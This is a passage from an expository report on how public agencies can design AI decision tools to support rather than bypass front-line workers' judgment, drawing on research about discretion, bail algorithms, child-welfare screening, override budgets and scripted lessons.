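# Designing AI to support front-line judgment instead of bypassing it

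## What front-line judgment is and how it acts as oversight

Front-line workers are the people in a public service who deal directly with the public and decide individual cases, such as teachers, caseworkers, nurses, inspectors, and police officers. They apply general rules to particular people and have discretion, meaning they can choose among the actions permitted in each case. For example, a caseworker decides whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline, and an inspector decides whether a violation calls for a warning or a fine.

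AI systems can now do much of this work. They can read a claimant's file, estimate a risk, and recommend or issue a decision. An agency that installs such a system decides how much judgment its workers keep, sometimes without discussing it. That choice affects speed, cost and accuracy, and less obviously, whether anyone is still in a position to notice when the system is wrong.

### Why general rules leave room for judgment

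The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of these jobs in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He called these workers "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their separate decisions add up to the policy an agency really has, whatever the legislature wrote. Writing more rules does little to reduce that power. Welfare regulations, he wrote, were so encyclopaedic and changed so often that workers could hold only to the most basic points of eligibility. Police officers saw more offences in a day than they could make arrests for, so they had to choose. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2018) came to a similar view after eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. He found that directives reaching the front desk were often vague or conflicting, and that the work was less rule-governed than it looks from outside.

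Even a worker who wants only to follow the rules has to decide which rule is relevant and what its words cover. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, takes this point from legal scholarship and compares how different disciplines see discretion. Lawyers treat it as authority that the rules delegate, within limits. Economists see an agent who knows more than the boss and may depart from the boss's interests, while sociologists see a professional trained to assess a situation. Arguments about AI in public services often depend on which view people hold. Those who hold the economists' view will want a system that limits discretion, and those who hold the sociologists' view will want one that preserves it.

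The other half of Lipsky's account is scarcity. In his examples, a legal-aid lawyer had 80 to 100 clients and was actively working for about a dozen of them, and an observer of one court found that it handled 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky argued that hiring more people rarely fixes this, because demand for a free service grows to meet the supply. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, complaints asking for city services rose by a third. He compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough new drivers to restore the traffic jam. If he was right, an AI system that halves the time a case takes will not by itself give workers more time for each person, since the agency may just handle more cases.

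Workers adapt to the shortage by limiting demand, settling for a narrower idea of the job and changing how they see their clients, until the gap between what they should do and what they can do becomes bearable. A public defender picks a few cases to fight and settles the rest. A teacher takes satisfaction in the few children who got real attention. Lipsky thought most of these workers were trying to do well at a job that nobody could do as described. But their routines become the service the public gets, and those routines can reflect favouritism as easily as good sense.

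### Four things a worker's judgment does

A worker who judges a case may be doing any of four things: fitting a rule to the case, noticing facts that are missing from the record, stopping a wrong decision, or reporting a pattern to people who can change the rule. The same worker usually does these together, so it is easy to treat them as one skill.

By discretion, most people mean fitting a rule to a case. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argued that human workers have an advantage in this because they can rethink where a rule's boundary lies before they decide an unfamiliar case. Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After the company made an exception for breastfeeding, its moderators met photographs in which the baby was not feeding, and had to work out the purpose of the exception before they could decide. A classifier, by contrast, applies the boundary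 it learned in training, and its developers can correct it only after it has decided. The difference is smaller now than it was in 2019 because a current language model can reason about an unfamiliar case before it answers, so an argument for keeping workers should not rest on machines being unable to interpret a rule.

Noticing missing facts is different because it depends on what reaches the decision-maker. Lipsky described legal-aid offices that trained a receptionist to find out quickly why someone was calling and refer the call accordingly. This was efficient, but it dealt only with the problem the caller raised. A caller might have a more serious problem, perhaps an easy one to solve, without knowing it was a legal one, and only a longer conversation would bring it out. Workers do not automatically have that conversation, either. In a study of two legal-aid offices that Lipsky reports,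 Carl Hosticka found that lawyers interrupted their clients 10.4 times in an average 35-minute interview, while clients interrupted 3.8 times. The lawyers were filling in forms, and when clients tried to tell the story in their own order, the lawyers kept steering them back to the questions on the page.

The power to stop a wrong decision shows most clearly where a rule leaves no official room for it. In the 1970s New York State set mandatory prison terms for drug dealers, with a minimum of life imprisonment that reached even methadone patients who occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, thought this far too severe and began charging such people with lesser crimes that carried sentences he considered fitting. An encoded rule has no equivalent of Kuh. As *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) puts the difference, an official at the front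 line can soften a rule for one person, whereas somebody has to redesign the system to soften a rule built into it. (Bovens and Zouridis described in 2002 how computerised agencies move discretion from the office to the system's designers.)

Workers report patterns upward less than they perform their other functions, partly because they are good at the others. American veterans' hospitals once barred doctors from treating outpatients unless the patients were awaiting admission. Doctors put patients they apparently had no plan to admit on the pre-admission list and treated them. When the hospitals allowed outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months. Lipsky interprets this as doctors imposing their own view of proper treatment on the organisation, which seems right, but the paperwork also made a bad rule look workable for years.

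Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured the same habit among nurses. In 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, they recorded 194 failures, mostly problems such as missing supplies, missing information or broken equipment. For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and nothing more. A nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, and brought back extra for her colleagues. Only 7 per cent of responses brought the cause to anyone's attention, even though the researchers counted any mention to a person who could act on it. Coping with these failures took an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Eight of the nine hospitals were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing, so bad nursing is an unlikely explanation. The nurses were busy, and most of those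 the researchers interviewed were pleased to have worked around an obstacle.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency, describes caseworkers doing extra "repair work" to compensate for algorithmic systems that functioned badly. This work protects families in the short run, but unless someone records it, it also keeps the designers from learning that their systems need fixing.

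Fitting a rule to a case produces a decision, and if a machine does this better than a tired caseworker, the public gains without losing a safeguard. Noticing, stopping and reporting act on a decision that came from somewhere else, so they count as front-line oversight, which means workers noticing, correcting and reporting cases in which a rule, script or AI output is wrong. Each requires something that the procedure being checked lacks. A system that works from the record may spot an inconsistency in it, but it cannot find a fact that nobody entered. A system that faithfully applies a faulty rule has no reason to stop. Printed rulebooks, scripted lessons and statistical scores need the same oversight as computer systems.

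Others can do some of the checking. Clients can appeal, auditors can sample old files, and an AI interviewer could ask a claimant the extra question. But clients appeal only after the harm is done, and only if they know the decision was wrong and dare to say so. Lipsky observed that many clients keep quiet because pressing their rights risks annoying the workers they depend on.

### The steps between substitution and augmentation

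In substitution, the system makes the judgment and the worker carries it out, confirms it or is absent. In augmentation, the worker makes the judgment and the system supplies information, advice or a check. Real deployments range from a fully automatic decision to a worker with a well-organised file.

| Step | What the system does | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | Decides the case and issues the decision | Nothing |
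| Worker confirms | Decides the case | Approves the decision so that it can go out |
| Worker may override | Sets a default that takes effect unless someone objects | Lets the default stand or departs from it |
| System advises first | Recommends a decision | Decides after seeing the recommendation |
| Worker decides first | Reviews the worker's judgment and flags doubts (a second check) | Decides, then reconsiders if there is a flag |
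| System only gathers information | Collects, sorts and summarises material | Decides from that material |

An invented benefits office illustrates the differences. Its 10 caseworkers each have 30 hours a week to decide cases, and the office receives 600 cases a week, so they have an average of 30 minutes per case. One claim is from a woman whose bank statement shows a deposit that would put her over the income limit if it were income. The deposit is a loan from her sister, and the office's rules don't count loans as income, but nothing in the file shows that it was a loan.

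If no worker is on the case, the refusal goes out and the woman has to appeal. If a caseworker confirms decisions, he sees a refusal with a sensible reason attached, and his only task is to approve it. An override design lets him object, but he would need to suspect something before he looked for grounds. If the system advises first, he makes the decision himself, but he already knows the recommendation when he reads the bank statement. If he has to decide before seeing any output, he must interpret the deposit himself, and he may well pick up the phone. The system's check afterwards can catch a rule he forgot, but it can't provide the information about the sister.

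The step at which the system only gathers information is mostly the safest for judgment, but it still has an effect. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, points out that tools for flagging or ranking cases determine which cases get attention, even though they do not decide outcomes. If the office's software sorts the 600 claims by apparent risk and puts the woman's near the bottom, her caseworker may have only four minutes left for her claim, even though he keeps full discretion over it.

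A system that lets workers override its defaults falls between supporting their judgment and bypassing it. Workers formally have the final say, but if they depart from only one default in a thousand, the system is making the judgment.

The phrase "human in the loop", common in policies and sales material, means that a person is involved in an automated process, but it doesn't specify how. It can describe a worker who confirms the system's decision, one who may override it, one who hears the system's advice before deciding, or one who decides before hearing it. A buyer who accepts the phrase in a contract without asking which step it refers to could get any of these. A 2022 survey by Green of forty-one policies on government algorithms, cited in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, found that the human oversight they prescribed often failed to give people meaningful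 control.

Two processes help to explain how a person can be present and still not check. Automation bias is following a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The caseworker who approves the refusal would show this bias if the sister's letter about the loan were in the attachments, but not if the file contained nothing about a loan. Deskilling is losing, or never developing, a skill because a system now does that work. It takes longer and is harder to see. A caseworker who has confirmed refusals for three years may no longer know what an odd deposit looks like, and a recruit who has never done anything else may never have learned.

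People deferred in this way before computers existed. Lipsky described "rubber-stamping", in which workers accept someone else's judgment to avoid making their own, and mentioned judges who in practice left sentencing to probation officers. A system's recommendation is one more judgment that a busy worker can accept.

### Whether removing the judgment removes the check

Anyone who designs or buys one of these systems needs to know how much checking is lost when workers no longer make the judgments. One position is that the checking can't be kept without the judging. The caseworker finds out about the loan because he has to decide the claim. If he no longer decides, he has no reason to read the statement closely or to phone, and he eventually loses his sense of which deposits are strange. The stakes are also higher than with a single careless worker, because an error in an encoded rule recurs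 in every case that meets the rule's conditions until somebody reports it.

The same evidence about front-line work can also support the opposing position. A court that disposes of most of its cases within a minute is not checking much. Nurses with good reputations reported almost none of the problems they met. If overloaded workers rarely catch errors and rarely report the ones they do catch, replacing them with a good system removes little actual oversight.

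Front-line workers' judgment is also uneven. In a study that Lipsky recounts, Ray Rist watched a kindergarten teacher sort children into ability groups by dress, manner, speech and family background before any testing, and then teach mostly the favoured group. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to integrate its projects racially by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who preferred their traditional clientele, elderly white tenants, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files. They were using the same power that Kuh used in New York. Some of the unevenness has no motive. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) reports that workers in a homelessness service overrode the official priorities most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year.

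The two camps are partly arguing about what fairness is. In *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery*, Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues (2025) distinguish equality from equity. Equality means treating like cases alike, and equity means treating unlike cases differently so that people end up with equal outcomes. A consistent system can do a lot for equality, at least among people whose records look alike. Equity requires somebody to find out how those people's circumstances differ. Discretion gives a worker room to do that, but it also gives the Boston clerk room to act as he did. So the fairness case for discretion depends on how workers in a particular office use it.

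Lipsky did not fully belong to either camp. He thought agencies should remove discretion that produced unfair treatment without a compensating benefit, such as a teacher's right to hit pupils. He also cautiously supported taking decisions about the level of welfare payments away from social workers, because by then their discretion was doing claimants little good. He worried about who would get the machines, and predicted that once the technology was good, the rich would keep paying for human teachers and doctors while the poor learned from machines and got their medical advice from a terminal.

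In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Stephen Goldsmith, a professor of urban policy there, argues for keeping front-line judgment but making it more consistent, through what he and Juncheng Yang call "accountable discretion". Workers get more room to decide and better information when they decide, and supervisors use AI to compare decisions across a team. The comparison reveals when one inspector gives warnings where colleagues give fines, or when penalties vary by race or neighbourhood. Goldsmith adds that such monitoring must not turn into surveillance. The idea is attractive because it responds to bias by watching discretion more closely instead of abolishing it. However, his examples are mostly of what a city could do, and he offers no measurements of whether decisions improved.

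Research on front-line work has paid more attention to how workers use their discretion than to whether anyone can hold them accountable for it. Chang and Brewer (2022), in *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration*, reviewed 214 articles published between 1980 and 2019 and counted the outcomes each one examined. Discretion came up 137 times, while accountability or managerial responsibility came up six times. The value of front-line judgment as oversight depends on how many wrong decisions workers catch now, how many of those an AI system would have got right anyway, and whether the exceptions workers make go to the people who need them. These vary from one office to the next, so an agency that has not measured them does not know what it would lose by bypassing front-line judgment.

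## Finding out what workers' judgment adds before changing the job

An agency should measure its workers' judgment before it introduces a new system, because the system's recommendations will change how they decide and so affect any later measurement. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, apparently because they changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

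### Recording how workers decide now

The study starts with a list of decisions in the order they occur, showing who makes each one and how much discretion the law allows. For example, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps that follow a call to the much-studied child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For the other reports, which mostly concern neglect and make up about 85 per cent of the paper's sample, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. If there is an investigation, a different caseworker visits the family, and decisions about services or removing a child come later. A tool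 for screeners therefore informs only one of these decisions, and only for some of the reports.

The next step is to record which facts settle a case and where the worker got them. In the invented benefits office, with its 10 caseworkers and 600 claims a week, each caseworker could record this on a card for every tenth claim. Four weeks would produce 240 cards. At two minutes each, they would take up eight of the 1,200 hours the caseworkers have for deciding claims. Taking every tenth claim stops people from choosing the memorable ones. Someone else then checks whether the deciding fact was in the file.

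*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the research group GroupLens, describes the kind of fact such cards would capture. A relative had told the Allegheny hotline that a couple were using cocaine in a filthy house and leaving their one-year-old unsupervised. Medical and criminal records showed past drug problems. A worker who visited found the house clean, the mother a year sober and the father employed, but the father said he was using again. A score built only from the medical and criminal records would include the past drug problems but none of the visit's findings, good or bad.

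Agencies that keep written notes can also study past cases. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared caseworkers' notes with the scores from a risk assessment form used in more than 30 American states and found that the scores often didn't match what the same caseworkers had written about a family's risk. An AI system trained on the scores would learn from the less informative record.

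Workers should record every departure from the rule, because a sample would miss most of them. If caseworkers handle 2,400 claims in four weeks and depart from the rule in 5 per cent of them, there will be 120 departures, and a one-in-ten sample would catch about 12. For each departure, workers should write down the decision the rule would have given, the decision they made and their reason, before anyone knows how the case turned out.

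### Overrides as a limited budget

A worker who rarely overrides the default may agree with it, or may be keeping overrides for the cases that matter most. *Budgeting Discretion*, by Pokharel, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler, models the second possibility. Overriding a default often uses up something scarce, such as a housing place or a supervisor's tolerance, so the model gives a worker a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the default gives it to the one that is worse off. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the difference in benefit, written Δ, is the gain from overriding.

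The best policy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose the worker has τ periods left, counting the present one, and k overrides left. The rule is then to override if there is a gain and

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total welfare the worker can expect from a given position by choosing well from then on. The right-hand side compares starting the next period with the override still unspent and starting it with one fewer.

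In the simplest example, a worker has one override to use over two periods. Suppose overriding would bring a gain in half of all cases, and those gains average 10. An override saved for the second period is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so the worker should use it in the first period only for a gain above 5. The worker should override for a gain of 7 but let the default stand for a gain of 4, even though the default is the worse decision for that case. In the second period, any gain is worth taking because there is nothing left to save for. If the gains are 4 and 16 equally often, this policy brings 7.75 on average, while overriding at the first opportunity brings 7.5.

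The worker who passes up the gain of 4 knows that the default is wrong. An audit that counts every case without an override as agreement would miss this, so workers should also record the cases where they would have overridden the default if there had been no downside for them.

The model also explains why sensible workers may override at different rates. The best rate depends on how the gains from overriding are distributed across cases. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as when a housing place prevents an imminent danger, the best policy is to wait for the enormous ones. If the gains are all of similar size, waiting achieves little and workers should use their overrides early. Doubling every gain wouldn't change the rate, because the threshold would also double and the same cases would clear it. However, the model assumes that workers can see how large each gain is, and real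 workers may not judge this accurately.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing, using their own judgment instead of a scoring formula. There was no written rule to compare against, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict the usual placement. They counted an override whenever the real placement differed from the prediction. Other agencies without a usable rulebook could do the same.

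Overrides varied with the supply of places. For each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had about 5 per cent lower odds of sending someone to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. This fits the model, since a free place makes an override easier. But the researchers call it a consistency check, because any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict the same.

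The researchers treat the peaks in overrides on Mondays and early in the fiscal year as only descriptive. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Workers who spend a budget early would produce such peaks, but so could staffing and intake schedules. Households that wait through a weekend may also be in worse shape by Monday, giving caseworkers more reason to depart from the usual placement. The researchers also could not observe the gains from overrides, so the data do not show whether the overrides helped anyone.

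### Comparing outcomes when some are missing

Comparing outcomes when workers depart from a rule with outcomes when they follow it can be a badly misleading test of whether the departures help. This is because of the selection problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can see. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants before trial and a judge detains 20 of them. The judge was right if all 20 would have missed court or committed a crime, but jailed 20 people for nothing if none would have. The records look the same in both cases because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released.

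Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this problem with 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic American city. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

The researchers solved the problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Because every judge received a similar mix of defendants, the misconduct rate for a judge who released nearly everyone would be close to the rate for all defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cutoff, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm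 had chosen whom to release. Then they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency or strictness alone would not make a judge appear less accurate.

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and on average their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had picked at random. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or faced a new arrest. Releasing everybody would have brought that rate to an estimated 14.7 per cent, with a standard error of one percentage point, so the judges do not seem to have been detaining the riskier people.

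The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They made better use of facts missing from its data, while using the facts in the data much as their colleagues did. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and had no more experience. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

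These results are a good reason not to assume that human discretion improves a system, but the judges had little opportunity to add anything. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A caseworker who can phone a claimant is more likely to find a fact that changes the decision. Bail judges also had a single legal aim, so their errors were easier to define than those of a caseworker balancing several.

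Algorithms do not always make more accurate decisions than people. In a randomised trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool alone, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate, though newer language models may do better than the one tested. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

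Public pressure does not reliably fix bad overrides. A second paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

Parole officers have a more hands-on job, and their overrides look better. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied officers in Georgia who could supervise people more or less closely than a risk score recommended. Within three years, police had rearrested 55 per cent of the people supervised more strictly than recommended, 62 per cent of those supervised as recommended, and 63 per cent of those supervised more leniently. These raw figures can't show what effect the overrides had, because the groups differed from the start. For example, the people supervised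 more strictly had fewer drug arrests and had served longer prison terms.

The researchers therefore looked at people near the score thresholds and relied on random assignment of officers. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending. Lenient ones made no significant difference, which suggests that officers could use them to save supervision time without obvious harm but does not prove that they were harmless. Both findings depend on officers having been assigned at random. Powell works for the Georgia agency that supervises parole.

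An agency can make its own comparison easier by assigning cases by rota and logging the assignments. The benefits office can also investigate the outcomes that its decisions would otherwise hide. A reviewer could take a random sample of refusals and grants, telephone the claimants and establish what the right decision would have been. The office should pool the results across caseworkers, because even with an average of about 610 cases per bail judge, the researchers considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

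### Screeners who compensated for a faulty score

The best-known evidence that front-line workers catch a system's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

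De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen in 2016 and 2017. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of the reports scored too low to investigation, and about 30 per cent of the others. The caseworkers who then visited the families opened cases for more than half of those whose reports were scored too low and 15 per cent of the rest. Screeners sent reports that should have carried the mandatory mark to investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

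The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, they still sent 57 per cent of those reports for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all reports marked mandatory. Below that level, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates. These errors matter too, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family.

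De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did as well as they did because they could still open the original records, where the missing information was available, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. The study could not test either explanation. If both are right, an agency that gives screeners a score without the records, or hires people who have only worked with a score, should expect its screeners to correct fewer of the score's errors.

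The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. It measured correctness against the tool's own score, calculated properly, so it shows that screeners could make up for a broken tool, but not whether they could improve on a working one. The screeners also don't seem to have identified the fault. Like the nurses who borrowed linen from another unit, they dealt with individual cases without fixing the cause. The researchers say workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

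In other settings, workers have gone along with a system. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined American immigration officers whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also cancelled out some of the officers' corrections by reversing more of their decisions to release. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, corrected many errors even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

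### Bias and inconsistency between workers

Discretion can also harm the people whom workers judge. Before Allegheny had its tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in risk, so Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated it for children with the same chance of later harm, using foster care placement as a proxy, and still found a gap of about 9 to 10 points. The gap also varied between screeners, so a family's chance of an investigation depended partly on who answered the phone. Screeners rarely learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little opportunity to improve.

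After the tool arrived, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points, and the differences among the 29 screeners whom the researchers could compare shrank. Screeners also missed fewer serious cases. The share of reports that they closed but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. The improvement was greatest for reports with the highest scores, which were investigated by default. Because the study mainly compares the years before and after the launch, other changes could have contributed. The overall gap also widened again in later years. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county.

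An earlier study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), seems to point the other way. It calculated that if the tool's first version had made the decisions alone from 2016 to 2018, it would have sent 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children to investigation, a gap of 20 points. When screeners used the tool, the gap was 9 points. The screeners told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

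The county then supplied a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in their *Extended Analysis*. The main finding held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for screeners using it. But the accuracy result reversed. The tool alone had been 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, and was now 2 points less accurate. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Neither the screeners nor the tool had changed between the two analyses, so an office that compares its workers with a system should agree on the data and exclusions with the people who maintain the records before it looks at the results.

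The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. In both cases, screeners with the tool had the smaller racial gap. But in Cheng's corrected data, the tool alone would have investigated 58 per cent of children, well above the screeners' rate, so some of the difference in the gaps may come from the number of investigations. The bail study avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant.

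*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers had access to a risk score in some cases but not others. Access to the score alone reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Only about 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, where half of reports involve a Black child.

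The benefits office could easily measure how consistent its caseworkers are by giving all 10 of them the same 20 old claims to decide separately. Any disagreement must come from the caseworkers, since the claims are identical. The exercise can't show what they would have learned by telephone, so it tests only the part of the job that depends on the file. The log of departures covers some of the rest. If caseworkers make exceptions more often for one ethnic group, the difference may reflect need, but the office shouldn't assume so. It should read the reasons they gave and check whether similar claimants from other groups got the same treatment.

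### Deciding what to keep, support or replace

The office should apply the test to each decision on its list, because a single job usually contains all three kinds of discretion. The test is whether workers use relevant facts that the file lacks, and whether their departures lead to better outcomes in comparable cases.

| What the study finds | What to do with the discretion | Example from the benefits office |
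|---|---|---|
| Workers find relevant facts outside the file, and their departures usually improve decisions without favouring a group | Keep it, with access to the original records and time to ask questions | Deciding whether an unusual deposit is income |
| Departures help in some workers' hands and not in others', or workers overlook facts in the file | Support it with information, training or a second check | Choosing which claimants to telephone |
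| The file holds every relevant fact, and departures bring no improvement or follow irrelevant facts | Replace it with a rule, and leave a way to report cases the rule gets wrong | Adding up declared income and comparing it with the limit |

Bias can move a decision down the table. If caseworkers' exceptions improve decisions on average but go mainly to claimants who resemble the caseworkers, the office should first try support, such as comparing exceptions across caseworkers, and turn to a rule if the pattern persists. It should also check whether a rule would be fairer, since the Allegheny tool on its own would have produced a wider racial gap than the screeners who used it.

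After a few months, it will still be unclear what workers' judgment adds to some decisions, especially where departures are rare. The office should leave those decisions to the worker and continue recording. It can introduce a rule later, but once caseworkers have stopped making a decision, it will be harder to find out what they used to notice.

The study may also lead the office to move some decisions from caseworkers to a rule. If the cards show that caseworkers often discover loans by telephone, the office can add a question about loans to the claim form. Most claimants' files will then record any loans, and a rule can handle their deposits. Caseworkers will still need to handle claimants who misunderstood the question and kinds of deposit the form doesn't mention.

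## How tightly to script the work, judged from scripted lessons in schools

An agency that leaves a task with its workers still has to decide how closely to instruct them. It can state the result it wants or write out every sentence a worker should say. AI has made detailed instructions easy to produce, since a language model can draft a script in minutes and put the next line on a worker's screen during a conversation. Schools tried scripted lessons long before AI could write them, and researchers have measured how much the pupils learned.

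### What a scripted lesson contains

A script fixes what a worker says or does, step by step. In a scripted lesson on letter sounds, the teacher reads a printed question aloud and gives a hand signal, and the whole class answers together. If a child gets it wrong, the teacher reads a printed correction and asks again. A structured guide fixes the content and sequence, so every class learns the same sounds on the same day, but the teacher chooses the words and decides how to respond to the children. Many programmes fall between the two. Their designers usually track fidelity, which is how closely teachers follow the programme as written.

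Reformers had practical reasons for wanting scripts. Teaching was uneven, so a child's progress depended on which classroom the child was in. New teachers had to invent lessons before they knew how to teach. Methods that had worked in trials spread slowly, and teachers often changed them. With a script, a few skilled designers can write a lesson once for thousands of teachers. In the 1950s and 1960s, some American reformers wanted "teacher-proof" materials, meant to work no matter who taught them.

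The best-known scripted programme is Direct Instruction, which Siegfried Engelmann and his colleagues developed in Illinois in the 1960s. Its designers test each script on pupils and rewrite the parts that confuse them. In 2018 Jean Stockard and colleagues combined the results of 328 studies of the programme and found an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 70 per cent of it. Stockard worked for an institute that promotes Direct Instruction, but the number of studies makes the result hard to dismiss.

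A much larger American effort went less well. From 2002 the federal Reading First programme gave states about a billion dollars a year to improve reading lessons in the first years of school. It did not require a script, but many schools spent the money on tightly specified commercial programmes. The Department of Education's 2008 impact study compared 248 schools on either side of the funding cut-offs. Teachers in funded schools spent about seven more minutes a day in first grade, and about ten more in second, on the recommended parts of reading instruction. First-graders became better at sounding out words, but reading comprehension, the outcome that mattered most, did not improve significantly in any of the three grades tested. Critics replied that many unfunded schools had adopted similar methods, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

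### The Bridge schools in Kenya

The best evidence for tight scripts comes from Bridge International Academies, a company that ran more than 400 low-cost private schools in Kenya. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) describes the lesson guides that teachers read from a tablet, which told them what to say and when to erase the blackboard, walk around the room or praise a pupil. Teachers also learned set routines for managing the class, such as "check, respond, leave", in which a teacher looks at one pupil's work, comments briefly and moves on to the next.

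The teaching these scripts replaced was not consistently good. In earlier surveys of Kenyan primary schools, only 40 per cent of teachers knew the minimum needed to teach the curriculum, and unannounced visitors found teachers absent from class 47 per cent of the time.

More than 25,000 children applied for 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools, and a lottery decided who got one. The winners and losers should therefore have been alike in everything else, including how ambitious their parents were, so the researchers could measure the schools' effect.

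Many scholarship winners never enrolled at Bridge, so the researchers started with the effect of winning instead of simply comparing pupils at Bridge with pupils elsewhere. Among primary pupils who would probably have gone to a public school, winning raised average test scores by 0.29 standard deviations, including the scores of winners who never enrolled. It also raised the share of children at Bridge by 35 percentage points. If the scholarship affected scores only by changing which school a child attended, the whole gain came from that 35 per cent of children, and the effect of attending Bridge was about 0.29 ÷ 0.35, or 0.83 standard deviations. The researchers' full calculation, which also accounts for time spent at the schools, gave 0.81 for two years at Bridge. For pre-primary children it gave 1.35. The researchers found little sign that families' savings on fees explained the gains.

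These are some of the largest effects in education research. In two years, primary pupils learned what would otherwise have taken them nearly three. The size of the figures depends partly on the researchers' choice to scale them by the spread of scores among fourth-graders. Scaled by the spread among children who had started in the same grade, the gains were 0.61 and 0.83, still larger than in 90 per cent of comparable studies.

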